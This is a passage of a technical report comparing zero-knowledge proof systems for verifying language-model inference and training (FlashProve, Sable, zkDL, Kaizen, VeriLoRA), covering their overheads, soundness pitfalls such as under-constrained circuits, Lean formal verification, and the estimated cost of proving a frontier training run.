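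*NanoZK* (2026) shortens the wait for a proof by proving each layer separately and linking the proofs with a chain of hashes. For a 12-layer model, 14 machines can work in parallel, with one for each layer, one for the embedding that turns tokens into numbers, and one for the output. The verifier takes about 22 milliseconds to check all the layers in sequence. This method doesn't reduce the overhead, because the total proving work stays the same.

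### FlashProve

In November 2026 Anthropic released FlashProve, an open-source prototype that its Frontier Red Team built with researchers at EPFL, MIT and StarkWare. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) presents inference proofs mainly as a way for users to check which model answered them. It also suggests they could help verify compliance with limits on the pace of AI development.

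On one H100, a newer data-centre GPU than the A100, FlashProve proves about 110 tokens per second for Llama 4 Maverick, an open Meta model with 400.7 billion parameters. The tested version stores the weights in 4 bits. *Anthropic’s FlashProve can prove which AI model really answered you* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the only earlier proof of this model took 14.3 hours for 1,000 tokens. FlashProve would prove 1,000 tokens in about 9 seconds at its full rate, or in about a minute when handling a single request. Some of the speedup over the earlier proof may come from hardware.

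Before serving any requests, the provider publishes a commitment to the weights, which takes about 39 minutes. *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that one commitment covers roughly 16 million requests. There is a limit because each proof opens a few positions in the encoded weights, and the random padding that hides the weights can only cover so many openings. One GPU would take almost five years to use up a commitment, while a thousand would take less than two days and then need another 39 minutes for a new one. This adds little overhead to inference, but a training run would need a new commitment after every step.

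#### Proving only the active experts

Maverick is a mixture of experts, which means that some of its layers contain many alternative sub-networks, the *experts*, and a small routing network picks a few of them for each token. Each token uses only about 16 billion of Maverick's 400.7 billion parameters. The prover has to show that the chosen experts' arithmetic is correct, but it can skip the other experts because the model didn't run them for that token. For a dense model of the same total size, FlashProve would have to prove about 25 times as much arithmetic in the matrix products.

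The saving in proving time can be much smaller than that. *Sable* allows a fairly direct comparison because it reports results for two models from the same family on the same GPU. Qwen3-32B is dense. Qwen3-30B-A3B has 128 experts in each layer and uses 8 of them per token, so it has 3.3 billion active parameters, about a tenth as many as the dense model. For one sequence of 4,096 tokens, the proof took 121.8 seconds for the dense model and 84.7 seconds for the model with experts, a saving of 30%. Using experts doesn't reduce the attention computation, and the proof still has to tie all 30.5 billion weights to the commitment, including those that no token used.

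The saving rose to about 63% when one proof covered four sequences, because the sequences shared the work on the weights. A mixture-of-experts model therefore benefits more from batching than a dense model.

#### Batching after the fact

A server has to generate a reply's tokens one after another, but a prover starts with the whole text, so it can run all positions through each layer together, as a server does when it processes a prompt (*prefill*). The prover can also collect many finished requests and prove them as a batch.

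Batching matters for FlashProve partly because Maverick's weights fill about 200 gigabytes even at 4 bits each and the GPU has 80. The prover keeps them in the server's main memory and sends them to the GPU one segment at a time. A batch of 24 requests can share each transfer, as well as other work that depends on the weights and not on the text. Razzaq (2026), in *Anthropic Releases FlashProve*, gives the rates for three batch sizes, with 1,024 tokens per request:

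| Requests in the batch | Tokens proved per second | GPU time per request |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 17.4 | 59 s |
| 24 | 111.2 | 9.2 s |
| 64 | 123.3 | 8.3 s |

Batching 24 requests instead of 1 cuts the overhead of each proof by a factor of more than six. Increasing the batch to 64 cuts it by only about another 10%, and that size is unreliable on 80-gigabyte cards, according to the code's performance guide. Batching has therefore already achieved most of the reduction it can here, and the remaining work grows with the number of tokens.

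Proving a batch of 24 takes nearly four minutes, so the proofs arrive after the replies. This delay would be a problem for someone who wants to check a reply before acting on it, but not for an auditor who reviews a provider's records the next day.

#### What the overhead of 70 to 95 means

The Anthropic team compared FlashProve with vLLM, a widely used program for serving language models, running Maverick in 8-bit floating point on eight H100s. Pogorelec gives a per-GPU overhead of about 72 times across runs and about 94 times at the heaviest load. The ratio is higher under heavy load because a busy server produces more tokens per GPU, so the plain computation takes less GPU time per token while the proof takes as long as it did.

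At these ratios, a provider that proved every request would need 70 to 95 GPUs to generate proofs for every GPU that serves users. If it proved only one request in a hundred, it would still need 70% to 95% more GPUs than it would without proofs.

The client downloads 6.5 megabytes once for the commitment and then 18.78 megabytes for each proof. Pogorelec reports that checking takes about 17 seconds on 24 processor threads or 21 seconds on one. The client needs no GPU and no access to the weights. These download sizes and checking times are inconvenient for a chat application, where the reply itself is a few kilobytes, but an auditor could easily accept them.

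#### What one proof covers

The rate of 110 tokens per second counts the tokens that the prover runs through the model, not the tokens in the reply. By default, one FlashProve proof takes a window of 1,024 tokens and shows that the model outputs one particular token next. A batch of 24 proofs therefore covers 24 output tokens in about 223 seconds, or one every 9 seconds. For a 300-token reply, the provider would need 300 proofs.

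FlashProve has an optional setting that checks every token of a stored reply at once, but it doesn't require each token to be the model's top choice. It uses a looser rule, probably because FlashProve proves an integer version of Maverick, whose top choice sometimes differs from that of the original 16-bit model. On two sets of Wikipedia text, the top choices differed at 6.8% and 9.4% of positions. Models are usually more predictable on text they generated, so the rate on real replies may be lower. But even at 1%, a 300-token reply would contain three mismatches on average, and a strict check would reject most honest replies from a provider that serves the original model.

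FlashProve also covers only *greedy decoding*, where the model always outputs the token with the highest probability. Commercial services normally pick at random among likely tokens, and FlashProve doesn't check that the provider did so fairly. It doesn't detect a reply that the provider cut short either, because the shortened reply is itself valid.

The window of 1,024 tokens is tiny by current standards, and the measured speed is higher than it would be for longer sequences because the work for attention grows with the square of the length. *Sable* reports that proving one sequence of 16,384 tokens took 1.57 times as long as proving four sequences of 4,096, which contain the same total number of tokens.

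### Why the ratios do not form a trend

The table compares the measured results. It includes *Sable* because the overhead is close to FlashProve's, but *Sable*'s proofs are not zero-knowledge. If a provider used *Sable* with secret weights, the proofs would leak the weights after about 20,000 uses.

| System | Model | What the proof covers | Proving time or rate | Hides the weights | Overhead |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
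| zkLLM (2024) | LLaMA-2-13B | 2,048 tokens | 803 s on an A100 | yes | about 2,400 (rough estimate) |
| zkGPT (2025) | GPT-2 | one forward pass | about 22 s on a CPU | yes | – |
| DeepProve (2026) | GPT-2 | all generated tokens | about 174 tokens a minute | yes | – |
| DeepProve (2026) | Gemma 3 | all generated tokens | about 86 tokens a minute | yes | – |
| FlashProve (2026) | Llama 4 Maverick | 24 windows of 1,024 tokens, one output token checked in each | 223 s on an H100 | yes | 72 to 94, against 8-bit vLLM |
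| *Sable* (2026) | Qwen2.5-32B | 4,096 tokens, the last 16 of them generated | 92.5 s on an RTX PRO 6000 | no | 50 against its own integer engine, about 90 against 8-bit serving |
| *Sable* (2026) | Qwen3-30B-A3B | 4,096 tokens, the last 16 of them generated | 84.7 s on an RTX PRO 6000 | no | 17 against its own integer engine, 41 against prefill alone |

Measured overhead fell from 2,400 in 2024 to 70 in 2026. There has clearly been a lot of progress, but the drop also reflects several things unrelated to better proof systems, so extrapolating from it would be misleading.

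**Hardware.** zkGPT ran on a CPU and FlashProve on an H100, one of the fastest GPUs available. noze's *Zero-knowledge proofs over inference*, a review of published figures, cites a 2025 preprint that reports a proving time of 150 seconds per token for Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters on a single processor core. FlashProve's rate is about 16,000 times higher on a model with twice as many active parameters, but an H100 does thousands of operations at once, and nobody can tell from these two figures how much of the difference comes from the chip. Differences between GPUs matter too. The one used for *Sable* has 3.5 times as many cores as zkLLM's A100, and they run at a higher clock speed.

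Whether DeepProve or FlashProve has the higher rate depends on which tokens are counted. DeepProve's rate is 174 tokens a minute, or about 3 per second, and FlashProve's is 110 per second. But if one counts only output tokens that the proof checks, FlashProve's rate drops to about 0.1 per second with its default setting. DeepProve's rate is higher on that count, but for a model more than a hundred times smaller than the active part of Maverick, so it doesn't show that DeepProve would be faster on a model of the same size.

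**The baseline.** Overhead depends on how fast the plain model runs, so a developer can report a low overhead by running that model inefficiently. The two rows for *Sable* show this effect. For Qwen2.5-32B, the proof took 92.5 seconds and the developer's own integer engine took 1.86 seconds for the same tokens, an overhead of 50. An ordinary serving program with 8-bit floating-point numbers needs only a little over a second, which raises the overhead to about 90. For Qwen3-30B-A3B, the overhead is only 17 because the integer engine generates text from this model very slowly, at 201 milliseconds per token. If one counts only the time to read the 4,096 tokens, the overhead is 41. At the other extreme, one author on the forum LessWrong measured a million-fold overhead.

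**Number formats.** The lower of the two figures for Qwen2.5-32B assumes that the provider serves the integer version to its users. That version takes about 1.8 times as long to run as the 8-bit one, but the overhead leaves out this slowdown because it affects both sides of the ratio. The integer version is also slightly worse than the 16-bit original. Its top choice matches the original's at 86.3% of positions, and its perplexity is 8.3% higher. The loss on standard tests is smaller. The integer versions of the two Qwen3 models score within 1.7 points of the originals in general knowledge and school mathematics.

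A provider could keep serving the original version and prove the integer version afterwards, but the two will sometimes disagree. Song objects that an honest provider could not produce a proof in those cases. Worse, the missing proofs leak information, because whether the two versions disagree depends on hidden values inside the model. A client who sends enough requests and notes which ones come back without a proof could gradually learn about those values. The objection applies to strict checks. FlashProve's looser rule for stored replies should make missing proofs rarer, but it also weakens the claim being proved, because more than one token can pass.

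Dividing the proving time by the number of parameters and the number of tokens gives a fairer comparison. For a mixture-of-experts model, only the active parameters count. By this measure, zkLLM takes 30.2 picoseconds (trillionths of a second) per parameter and token, FlashProve 0.56, and *Sable* 0.48 to 0.75 on its dense model. noze also reports on Attestable, a start-up that claims 53 to 77 tokens per second for Gemma 4 31B on one H100, which would be 0.42 to 0.61 picoseconds. Attestable has released nothing that outsiders could rerun.

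Three separately developed provers take about half a picosecond on recent GPUs. This figure is better evidence of the state of the art than any of the overheads, because it doesn't depend on how efficiently someone ran the model without a proof. It still depends on the GPU, and it doesn't hold when the proving work doesn't grow with the active parameters. For Qwen3-30B-A3B the figure is 3.4 to 6.3 picoseconds, because attention and the unused experts make up so much of the proof.

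### Can a false statement pass?

All of these measurements assume that the proof system is sound, but a badly written circuit can make it unsound even when the underlying mathematics is right. Programmers have to turn each operation into equations, and if they leave out an equation, the prover can choose a value that the computation should have fixed. Cryptographers call such a circuit *under-constrained*.

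For example, when dividing 17 by 5 in ordinary whole numbers, only the quotient 3 and the remainder 2 pass both the multiplication check and the range check on the remainder. But in the field with p = 101, a dishonest prover could supply the quotient 64 and the remainder 0, because 5 × 64 = 320, which leaves 17 after division by 101. Both checks would pass, and the verifier would accept a proof that 17 divided by 5 is 64. To prevent this, the circuit also has to check that the quotient is small.

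Ordinary testing tends to miss such errors because an honest prover always supplies 3 and 2, and its proofs pass with or without the extra check. To find the error, someone has to think of the attack and try it.

Similar gaps can appear when a design that works for small models is used on a large one. Many provers, including *Sable*, use a lookup argument that counts, in the field, how often each row of the table occurs. In a field with p elements, p counts as zero, so a prover could use exactly p copies of a row that isn't in the table, and the false entries would cancel out. With a 31-bit field, p is about 2.1 billion, which is more lookups than any small network needs. But the proof for one sequence of 16,384 tokens through Qwen2.5-32B uses about 720 billion. The developer therefore split the lookups into groups of at most about 1.07 billion, each with its own count, and also added two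 range checks per layer to close gaps like the one in the division example.

Errors of this kind do get into released software. *AI meets Cryptography 2* (Chaliasos and Pham, 2026) describes one in OpenVM, a widely used zkVM. One of OpenVM's libraries checks equations between points on elliptic curves, which many digital signatures rely on. To save work, the library accepted a helper value from the prover but didn't fully check that this value belonged to the right set of numbers. A malicious prover could therefore make any such equation appear true. An AI auditing tool found the flaw, people confirmed it, and OpenVM's developers have fixed it. The zkVM's proof system was sound, so only programs that used the library were at risk.

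This case is relevant to training because the floating-point precompiles that Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues propose would contain many rules for rounding, exponents and special cases. A missing condition in any of them could let a developer prove a training step that never happened.

#### What the Lean proofs establish

The FlashProve team addresses this problem with *formal verification*. They wrote the protocol in Lean, a language for stating theorems and proofs so precisely that a computer can check every step. Constantin reports that Anthropic's AI model Claude helped build FlashProve, and that the team used Lean because people find Claude's choices hard to audit.

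The theorems state that the protocol is complete, sound and zero-knowledge. The team also proved that a verifier written in Lean accepts only statements to which the soundness theorem applies. A missing range check in the protocol would make the soundness theorem false, so Lean would not accept a proof of it. This guarantee is much stronger than a review by experts, who would have to notice the omission themselves.

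The Lean verifier is slow, and clients are meant to use a separate C++ program. The two agreed on every test proof, but nobody has proved that they always agree, so a mistake in the C++ code could let a false proof through. An auditor can run the Lean verifier instead, at least in a high-stakes dispute.

The prover has not been formally verified. This doesn't affect soundness, because the theorem covers dishonest provers and a faulty prover can do no more harm than a dishonest one. But zero knowledge depends on the prover following the protocol. If the code reused random masks, for example, the weights could leak even though every proof was valid and every theorem true. An unverified prover is therefore a risk to the developer, not to the auditor.

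Someone also has to check that the theorems describe the intended system. FlashProve exists as a paper, a Lean protocol and running code, and Pogorelec notes that the team does not promise that all three match. Checking this requires a person to read the Lean statements, and the team provides an interactive tool to make that easier. If the Lean description of Maverick got the attention formula wrong, Lean would correctly verify a proof system for a slightly different model.

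Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog for mathematicians who use Lean, gives similar advice for mathematics in general. A successful check is an important signal, but if an AI wrote the code, readers should run some tests before relying on it. The code can assume an extra axiom or define a word like "sound" so loosely that the theorem becomes trivial. Such tests take far less work than checking the whole proof by hand. A regulator would also have to compare the Lean statements with the rule it wants to enforce, which Lean cannot do.

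## How much does it cost to prove a training step?

Published proofs of a single training step take from about a second, for a network with about 10 million parameters, to more than twenty minutes. For models with billions of parameters, researchers have so far proved steps that train a small add-on and leave the rest of the model unchanged. Each proof takes a few minutes on one GPU. Where the overhead can be calculated, it is a factor of a few hundred to a few thousand, compared with 40 to 95 for the fastest inference provers.

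### Logistic regression

The simplest model in this literature is logistic regression, which multiplies each input feature by a weight, adds the results and turns the total into a probability. Garg and colleagues proved the training of a logistic regression model on 262,144 records with 1,024 features each, about 4 gigabytes of data. One pass through the data in batches of 1,024 records takes 256 steps.

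The protocol builds on *MPC-in-the-head*. The prover simulates 512 parties training the model together by secure multiparty computation, and commits to a record of what each party would have seen. The verifier picks some parties at random and checks that their records fit an honest run. Cheating would leave contradictions between the records, and the few records that the verifier inspects don't contain enough information to reveal the data.

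This method makes rounding efficient, which matters because fixed-point training has to round after every multiplication. Suppose the parties hold a secret number, 1,234, in pieces and want to drop its last two digits. They add a random number, 5,678, also held in pieces, and reveal only the sum, 6,912. The sum ends in 12 and the random number ends in 78. Since 12 − 78 = −66, which becomes 34 after adding 100, the secret must end in 34. The parties can do this last calculation on their pieces, subtract the 34 and divide by 100 to get 12, without anyone seeing 1,234. They don't need to use a lookup table or split the number into bits.

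An MPC-in-the-head proof normally grows as large as the computation. Garg and colleagues reduce its size by replacing much of each inspected record with a short proof that the party did its additions and multiplications correctly. The whole proof is under 350 megabytes, less than a tenth of the size of the data, and takes the verifier less than half a minute to check.

On a single processor thread, the part of the proof that concerns the model took 518 seconds. Checking that the prover had encoded the data consistently took another 3,690 seconds. Ordinary training took about 1 second, or 11.5 seconds in the 128-bit field that the proof uses. The two overheads from the first section come from these times:

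(518 + 3,690) / 1 ≈ 4,200
(518 + 3,690) / 11.5 ≈ 366

Neither figure includes a preparatory phase, which Garg and colleagues didn't time. But the data checks don't depend on the model, so a developer could reuse them to train a second model on the same data. The overhead for the second model would be about 518 times ordinary training.

The proof takes about 16 seconds per step, averaged over 256 steps, for a model with only about a thousand weights. This was still an advance in scale, because an earlier attempt by other researchers to prove the training of a linear model ran out of memory with 2,000 data points.

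### Two networks with 10 million parameters

In *zkDL*, Sun, Bai and colleagues (2023) proved training steps for a network with eight hidden layers of 1,024 units each and about 10.5 million parameters. The network learned to classify images from CIFAR-10, a standard dataset of small images, in batches of up to 64. The prover ran on an A100 and used fixed-point numbers.

Like the small network from the first section, this one replaces negative totals with zero. For each hidden total, the prover commits to its size and to a bit that is 1 if the total is positive. In the small network, the totals are 7 and −1, so the sizes are 7 and 1 and the bits are 1 and 0. Multiplying each size by its bit gives the outputs of the forward pass, 7 and 0. The prover uses the same bits in the backward pass, where multiplying the two units' incoming gradients, 8 and 20, by the bits gives 8 and 0.

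Because the prover has committed to these values at every layer, it can prove the layers in any order. It can even stack the same operation from all layers and many training steps into one large sumcheck. The effect on speed is large, as these figures for batches of 64 show:

| Steps proved together | Proving time per step | Checking time per step | Commitments and proof per step |
|---|---|---|---|
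| 1, one layer after another | 49 s | 46 s | 835 KB |
| 1, layers combined | 6.2 s | 6.3 s | 282 KB |
| 4 | 1.9 s | 1.9 s | 123 KB |
| 16 | 0.84 s | 0.84 s | 62 KB |
| 1,024 | 0.86 s | 0.19 s | 8.7 KB |

The paper's headline figure of less than a second per step therefore holds only for steps proved in groups of about 16 or more. A developer who had to prove a single step, for example because an auditor picked it at random, would need 6.2 seconds.

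Stacking speeds up the prover because a single layer of this network is too small to keep an A100 busy, although in theory it doesn't reduce the amount of proving work. Beyond 16 steps, the GPU's memory is full and the proving time stops falling. Stacking would probably help less with a much larger network, because one step would fill the GPU by itself.

Batch size hardly affects the proving time per step either. Going from 16 images to 64 raised it from 0.83 to 0.84 seconds, so the proving time per image fell almost fourfold, and larger batches would reduce it further. The time per step barely changes probably because most of the committed data relates to the weights. The network has 10.5 million weights but only about half a million hidden values for a batch of 64.

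Kaizen, the system described in *Zero-Knowledge Proofs of Training for Deep Neural Networks*, also handles a network with 10 million parameters but takes far longer. The February 2024 version of the paper reports 22 minutes of proving time per step for VGG-11, an image-recognition network, with batches of 16. *zkLLMPoT* later cites about 15 minutes.

#### Why Kaizen takes so much longer

Kaizen takes 22 minutes per step, about 1,500 times as long as zkDL takes per step when it proves 1,024 steps together. Part of the difference comes from that grouping. Kaizen produces a proof after every step, so the developer doesn't have to decide the number of steps in advance. It is fairer to compare Kaizen with zkDL proving a single step, which takes 6.2 seconds. Kaizen then takes about 210 times as long, or 145 times if it needs only 15 minutes.

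VGG-11 also does more arithmetic per image than zkDL's network. zkDL's network is fully connected, so it uses each weight once per image, while VGG-11 is convolutional and applies the same small sets of weights at many places in an image. VGG-11's forward pass takes about 150 million multiplications for a 32 × 32 pixel image, the size used in CIFAR-10, compared with 10.5 million for zkDL's network. Kaizen's batch is only a quarter as large as zkDL's, so per step it has about four times as much arithmetic to prove and between four and five times as many hidden values.

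This leaves a factor of roughly 40 to 60 to be explained by the hardware, the recursion and other differences in design. zkDL runs on a GPU and Kaizen on an ordinary processor, and there is no standard factor for converting between the two. Xia and colleagues compared an A100 with a server processor on seven kinds of cryptographic operation and found that the GPU's advantage was as small as 1.7 times and varied by three orders of magnitude. The largest ratios are inflated because some of the processor programs used only one thread.

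Recursion adds work because each step's proof must also show that the previous step's proof was checked. Kaizen is 43 times as fast as generic recursive proofs, which implies that those would take about 16 hours per step. Much of the speedup comes from a commitment scheme that lets the prover merge its openings from one step to the next instead of checking each one separately inside the new proof.

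The extra work gives the auditor a single 1.36-megabyte proof that covers the entire run and takes 103 milliseconds to check. With zkDL, the auditor's download and checking time grow with the length of the run. For 100,000 steps in groups of 1,024, the auditor would have to download almost 900 megabytes of proofs, spend more than five hours checking them, and confirm that each group starts from the final weights of the previous one. To prove a group, the developer has to keep the weights from all 1,024 steps, about 43 gigabytes for this small network.

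For the developer, however, zkDL is much faster. It would prove 100,000 steps in about a day on one A100, while Kaizen would need about four years at 22 minutes per step, or almost three at 15. Kaizen is better for an auditor with little computing power, but zkDL takes far less machine time overall, even including the auditor's five hours. A developer could combine the two approaches by stacking steps into groups and using recursion only to join the groups. A group of a thousand steps would then need one recursive check instead of a thousand.

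With either approach, the work still grows in proportion to the number of steps. Tan, Gascón and colleagues (2025) try to avoid this in *Founding Zero-Knowledge Proofs of Training on Optimum Vicinity* by proving that the finished model is close to the best possible one for its data, however the developer found it. This works for models like logistic regression, where the training problem has a single best solution and simple mathematics can show how far the model is from it, but deep networks have no such test.

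### Differentially private training

Some proofs cover *differentially private* training, which protects the people in the dataset by limiting how much any single example can influence the model. At each step, the developer computes a separate gradient for every example, shrinks (or "clips") any gradient that is too large, adds all the gradients together and then adds random noise. Someone whose medical record is in the data has good reason to want proof that the developer did this, because a model trained without enough noise looks much like one trained with enough.

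These proofs take a long time even for small tasks. *zkLLMPoT* cites a 2024 proof by Shamsabadi and others that took on the order of 100 hours on CIFAR-10. That figure covers a whole training run, so it isn't directly comparable to the per-step times for zkDL and Kaizen.

A later system, VeriDP, proves each step as it happens. Xia and colleagues list its proving time as 0.34 to 8.5 seconds per example on one processor core, for networks with up to 11.2 million parameters. At 8.5 seconds per example, proving one pass through the 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10 would take about 118 hours. Memory is the main limit on network size.

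Clipping causes much of the difficulty. In ordinary training, one matrix product computes the weight gradients and sums them over the whole batch, so the prover handles only the total. With clipping, the prover needs each example's gradient separately. For a network with 10 million parameters and a batch of 64, that means 640 million numbers instead of 10 million. The prover must also show that it computed the size of each gradient correctly, which takes a square root or an equivalent check, and that the noise came from a source it couldn't influence. Batching, which makes zkDL's proofs much more efficient, helps far less here.

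### Fine-tuning a small add-on

The largest models in any published proof of training have 13 billion parameters, but the proofs cover only LoRA fine-tuning. LoRA freezes a weight matrix W and adds the product of two thin matrices to it:

W′ = W + BA

If W has 5,120 rows and 5,120 columns, it contains 26 million weights. With a *rank* of 8, B has 5,120 rows and 8 columns, and A has 8 rows and 5,120 columns. Together they contain about 82,000 weights, or 0.3% as many as W. Training changes only A and B, which make up the *adapter*.

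Liao, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *zkLoRA* (since renamed VeriLoRA), proved single LoRA steps for six language models on one 80 GB A100. Each proof covered the forward pass, the backward pass and the update. Each step used one text from a public collection of web pages, and the adapters changed only one matrix in each attention layer. Proving took 122 seconds for a model with 3 billion parameters and 249 seconds for Meta's open model OPT-13B.

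The backward pass needs lookup tables for derivatives and a proof that the prover swapped the rows and columns of matrices correctly. Softmax, which appears in both passes, would need a single table too large to build, so VeriLoRA splits each exponent into five digits. Since eᵃ⁺ᵇ = eᵃ × eᵇ, the prover can look up each digit in its own table of 65,536 rows and multiply the results.

The 249 seconds don't include making the commitments, which took another 554 seconds for OPT-13B. Liao and colleagues describe these as commitments to the intermediate values, which are new at every step, so the developer would have to repeat this work each time. Commitments to the frozen weights would need to be made only once. The true time per step may therefore be closer to 800 seconds.

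#### Why the adapter saves so much

Proving a LoRA step takes much less work than proving an update of every weight, mainly because so few numbers change. After an ordinary step on OPT-13B, the prover has to commit to all 13 billion new weights. With a rank-8 adapter on one matrix in each of the model's 40 layers, it commits to about 3.3 million, or 4,000 times fewer. The optimiser's work shrinks by the same factor. VeriLoRA reduces it further by using plain gradient descent, which needs none of Adam's running averages, square roots or divisions.

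LoRA also removes one of the three matrix products for each frozen matrix, because the prover doesn't need gradients for weights that never change. The prover still has to show that the forward product is correct and that the error was passed back correctly to the previous layer, so this saves only about a third of the arithmetic in the matrix products. A LoRA proof therefore can't take much less computation than a proof of inference on the same text, however small the adapter is.

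*Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) estimates that training only adapters reduces the number of constraints in a typical transformer layer about tenfold. With texts of 2,048 tokens, its prover takes 16.8 seconds per step for adapters of rank 8 and 31.2 seconds for rank 16. It uses recursion to combine 10,000 steps into one 2.6-megabyte proof, which a laptop can check in 132 milliseconds.

These times look far shorter than VeriLoRA's, but they are hard to interpret. Xia and colleagues note that the paper doesn't report the size of the model, and list its hardware as two to four GPUs. Doubling the rank from 8 to 16 also nearly doubled the time, even though it adds well under 1% to the arithmetic of a large model and should barely affect the time needed to prove the entire step. Nearly all of the proving work therefore seems to concern the adapter, and the proof may assume, without checking,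 that much of the frozen model's computation is correct.

#### The overhead of one LoRA step

Xia and colleagues, who include one of VeriLoRA's developers, later reran the system with texts of known length. Proving one training step of a 13-billion-parameter model on 2,048 tokens took 327 seconds on an A100.

The time for the plain step has to be estimated. Training usually takes 6 FLOP per parameter per token, including 2 for weight gradients. LoRA skips nearly all of those 2, which leaves about 4. The estimate assumes, like the one for zkLLM, that the A100 runs at half its peak speed, or about 1.56 × 10¹⁴ FLOP per second.

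- Plain arithmetic: 4 × 13 × 10⁹ × 2,048 ≈ 1.06 × 10¹⁴ FLOP
- Plain time: 1.06 × 10¹⁴ / (1.56 × 10¹⁴) ≈ 0.68 seconds
- Overhead: 327 / 0.68 ≈ 480

Xia and colleagues put the overhead at about three orders of magnitude. The two estimates are compatible because the ratio depends on the length of the text. Based on their reported breakdown of proving time, a step with only 64 tokens would take about 45 seconds to prove. Cutting the number of tokens by a factor of 32 would reduce the proving time by only a factor of 7, because opening the frozen weights takes about 12 seconds either way. Longer texts or larger batches would lower the overhead, as long as the proof still fits in memory.

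The 327 seconds come to about 12 picoseconds per parameter per token, compared with about half a picosecond for the fastest inference provers. A LoRA step takes twice as much arithmetic as a forward pass, and the A100 is older than the GPUs in those tests, but that isn't enough to explain a 25-fold difference. Applying the newer inference techniques could probably make fine-tuning proofs several times faster, because both types of proof use sumchecks and lookups for the same kinds of operation.

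The checking time may also be a problem. Liao and colleagues report 2 to 4 seconds per step, but in the later tests checking took 14% to 31% as long as proving. At that rate, an auditor would need at least 45 seconds to check the proof that took 327 seconds, far longer than the developer spent computing the step. VeriLoRA produces a separate proof for each step, so the checking time adds up over the run.

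### Has anyone proved backpropagation above a million parameters?

Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues are inconsistent about what others have achieved. In the overview of their open problems, they say nobody has demonstrated a zero-knowledge proof of backpropagation (the computation in the backward pass) for a model with at least a million parameters. In their detailed description of the same problem, they make only the narrower claim reported earlier, about full language models in native floating-point arithmetic.

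The broad claim is wrong. In 2023, zkDL proved complete training steps for a network with 10.5 million parameters, including the gradients and updates of every weight. Kaizen did the same in 2024 for a different kind of network of about the same size. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues cite zkDL elsewhere in their paper as a proof of training for models with tens of millions of parameters.

The narrower claim fits all of these results. zkDL and Kaizen trained image classifiers, while VeriLoRA passed the error back through language models with up to 13 billion parameters but updated only the adapters. All three used integers or fixed-point numbers instead of the floating-point numbers used in ordinary training. However, the detailed description also says that existing demonstrations cover only LoRA fine-tuning and forward inference, which again omits zkDL and Kaizen.

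More recent work hasn't closed this gap. Ray and El Jazmi (2025) proved backpropagation inside a secure virtual machine, using only cryptography that should withstand quantum computers. The prover's work grows linearly with the size of the computation, while the verifier's grows logarithmically. Their system is closer to the zkVM design that Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues propose, but Ray and El Jazmi also chose fixed-point numbers because floating-point arithmetic would have required much more computation.

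The first target set by Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues is a million-parameter transformer. That is a tenth of the size of zkDL's network, so the size would not be new. The hard part is the number format, because the gradients have to match the GPU's bit for bit. One zkDL step with a batch of 64 involves about 2 billion multiply-adds. At an estimated 90 constraints each, proving them in floating point would take about 1.8 × 10¹¹ constraints. A GPU that handles a million constraints per second would need 50 hours for the step that zkDL proved in 6.2 seconds with integers.

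## How far are these costs from a frontier training run?

Training Llama 3.1 405B cost about $100 million. If training could be proved as efficiently as the fastest provers handle inference, a full proof of that run would cost around $10 billion. At the overhead researchers have measured for fine-tuning steps, it would cost about $100 billion. Both estimates assume integer arithmetic, but Meta's GPUs used floating-point arithmetic, which would be so expensive to prove that a dollar estimate would mean little.

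### Pricing one documented run

Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues use the training of Llama 3.1 405B as their reference run. The run used about 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP on 16,384 H100s, and published estimates of its cost range from $60 million to $120 million. At 40% of peak 16-bit speed, a typical rate for large training runs, each GPU would have done about 3.96 × 10¹⁴ FLOP per second.

- GPU time: 3.8 × 10²⁵ / (3.96 × 10¹⁴) ≈ 9.6 × 10¹⁰ seconds ≈ 26.7 million GPU-hours
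- Duration: 26.7 million / 16,384 ≈ 1,630 hours ≈ 68 days

An hour of proving on a GPU should cost about as much as an hour of training, so proving a $100 million training run would cost roughly $100 million times the proving overhead.

| Overhead | Where the figure comes from | What it covers of the backward pass | Price of a full proof | Time on the same 16,384 GPUs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70 to 95 | FlashProve, inference | nothing | $7 billion to $9.5 billion | 13 to 18 years |
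| 1,000 | VeriLoRA, one fine-tuning step | the error signal, but weight gradients only for the adapter | $100 billion | 186 years |
| 500,000 | an estimate for inference from 2025 | nothing | $50 trillion | 93,000 years |

To finish in 68 days instead, the developer would need 70 to 95 times as many GPUs as it used for training, or 1.1 to 1.6 million H100s, even at the lowest overhead.

Using FlashProve's figure for training assumes that the backward pass is no harder to prove, relative to the work of computing it, than the forward pass. This is plausible for the matrix products, because they have the same sizes in both directions. But gradients need more digits, and no system has proved a full backward pass at anything close to this scale.

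FlashProve's baseline is also wrong for training, because it is a server that generates text token by token, which uses a GPU less efficiently than training does. Using the proving time of 0.56 picoseconds per parameter and token avoids this problem. Llama 3.1 has 405 billion parameters and was trained on 15.6 trillion tokens, so proving its forward passes would take about 980 million GPU-hours. Tripling that to include the backward pass gives 2.9 billion GPU-hours, which is 110 times the training run without proofs and would cost about $11 billion. This is close to the range in the table, so $10 billion is a fair round number.

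Committing to the new weights after every step would add little to the work of proving the run, because each step covers 16 million tokens. FlashProve takes 39 minutes to commit to Maverick, which is almost the same size as Llama 3.1 405B. The run would have about a million steps, so committing to the weights after each one would take about 650,000 GPU-hours. Committing to Adam's two running averages as well would bring the total to about 2 million. Maverick's weights have only 4 bits each and training needs more, but even ten times as many GPU-hours would add less than 1% to the proof.

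The overhead of 1,000 is Xia and colleagues' figure for a LoRA step. It is too high for a system built today because it comes from an older GPU and older proof techniques. It also leaves out the gradients of the frozen weights, so full training would add to the overhead. The improvements in hardware and proof techniques probably outweigh the added gradients, so an integer proof of full training built with current techniques would likely have an overhead between 100 and 1,000.

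None of this applies to native floating-point numbers. The run involved about 1.9 × 10²⁵ multiply-adds. At an estimated 90 constraints per multiply-add and a million constraints per second per GPU, proving them all would take 1.7 × 10²¹ GPU-seconds, an overhead of about 18 billion times. This is why Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues, who insist on native floating point, have the auditor check random samples instead of proposing a full proof.

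### Where the estimate of 500,000 comes from

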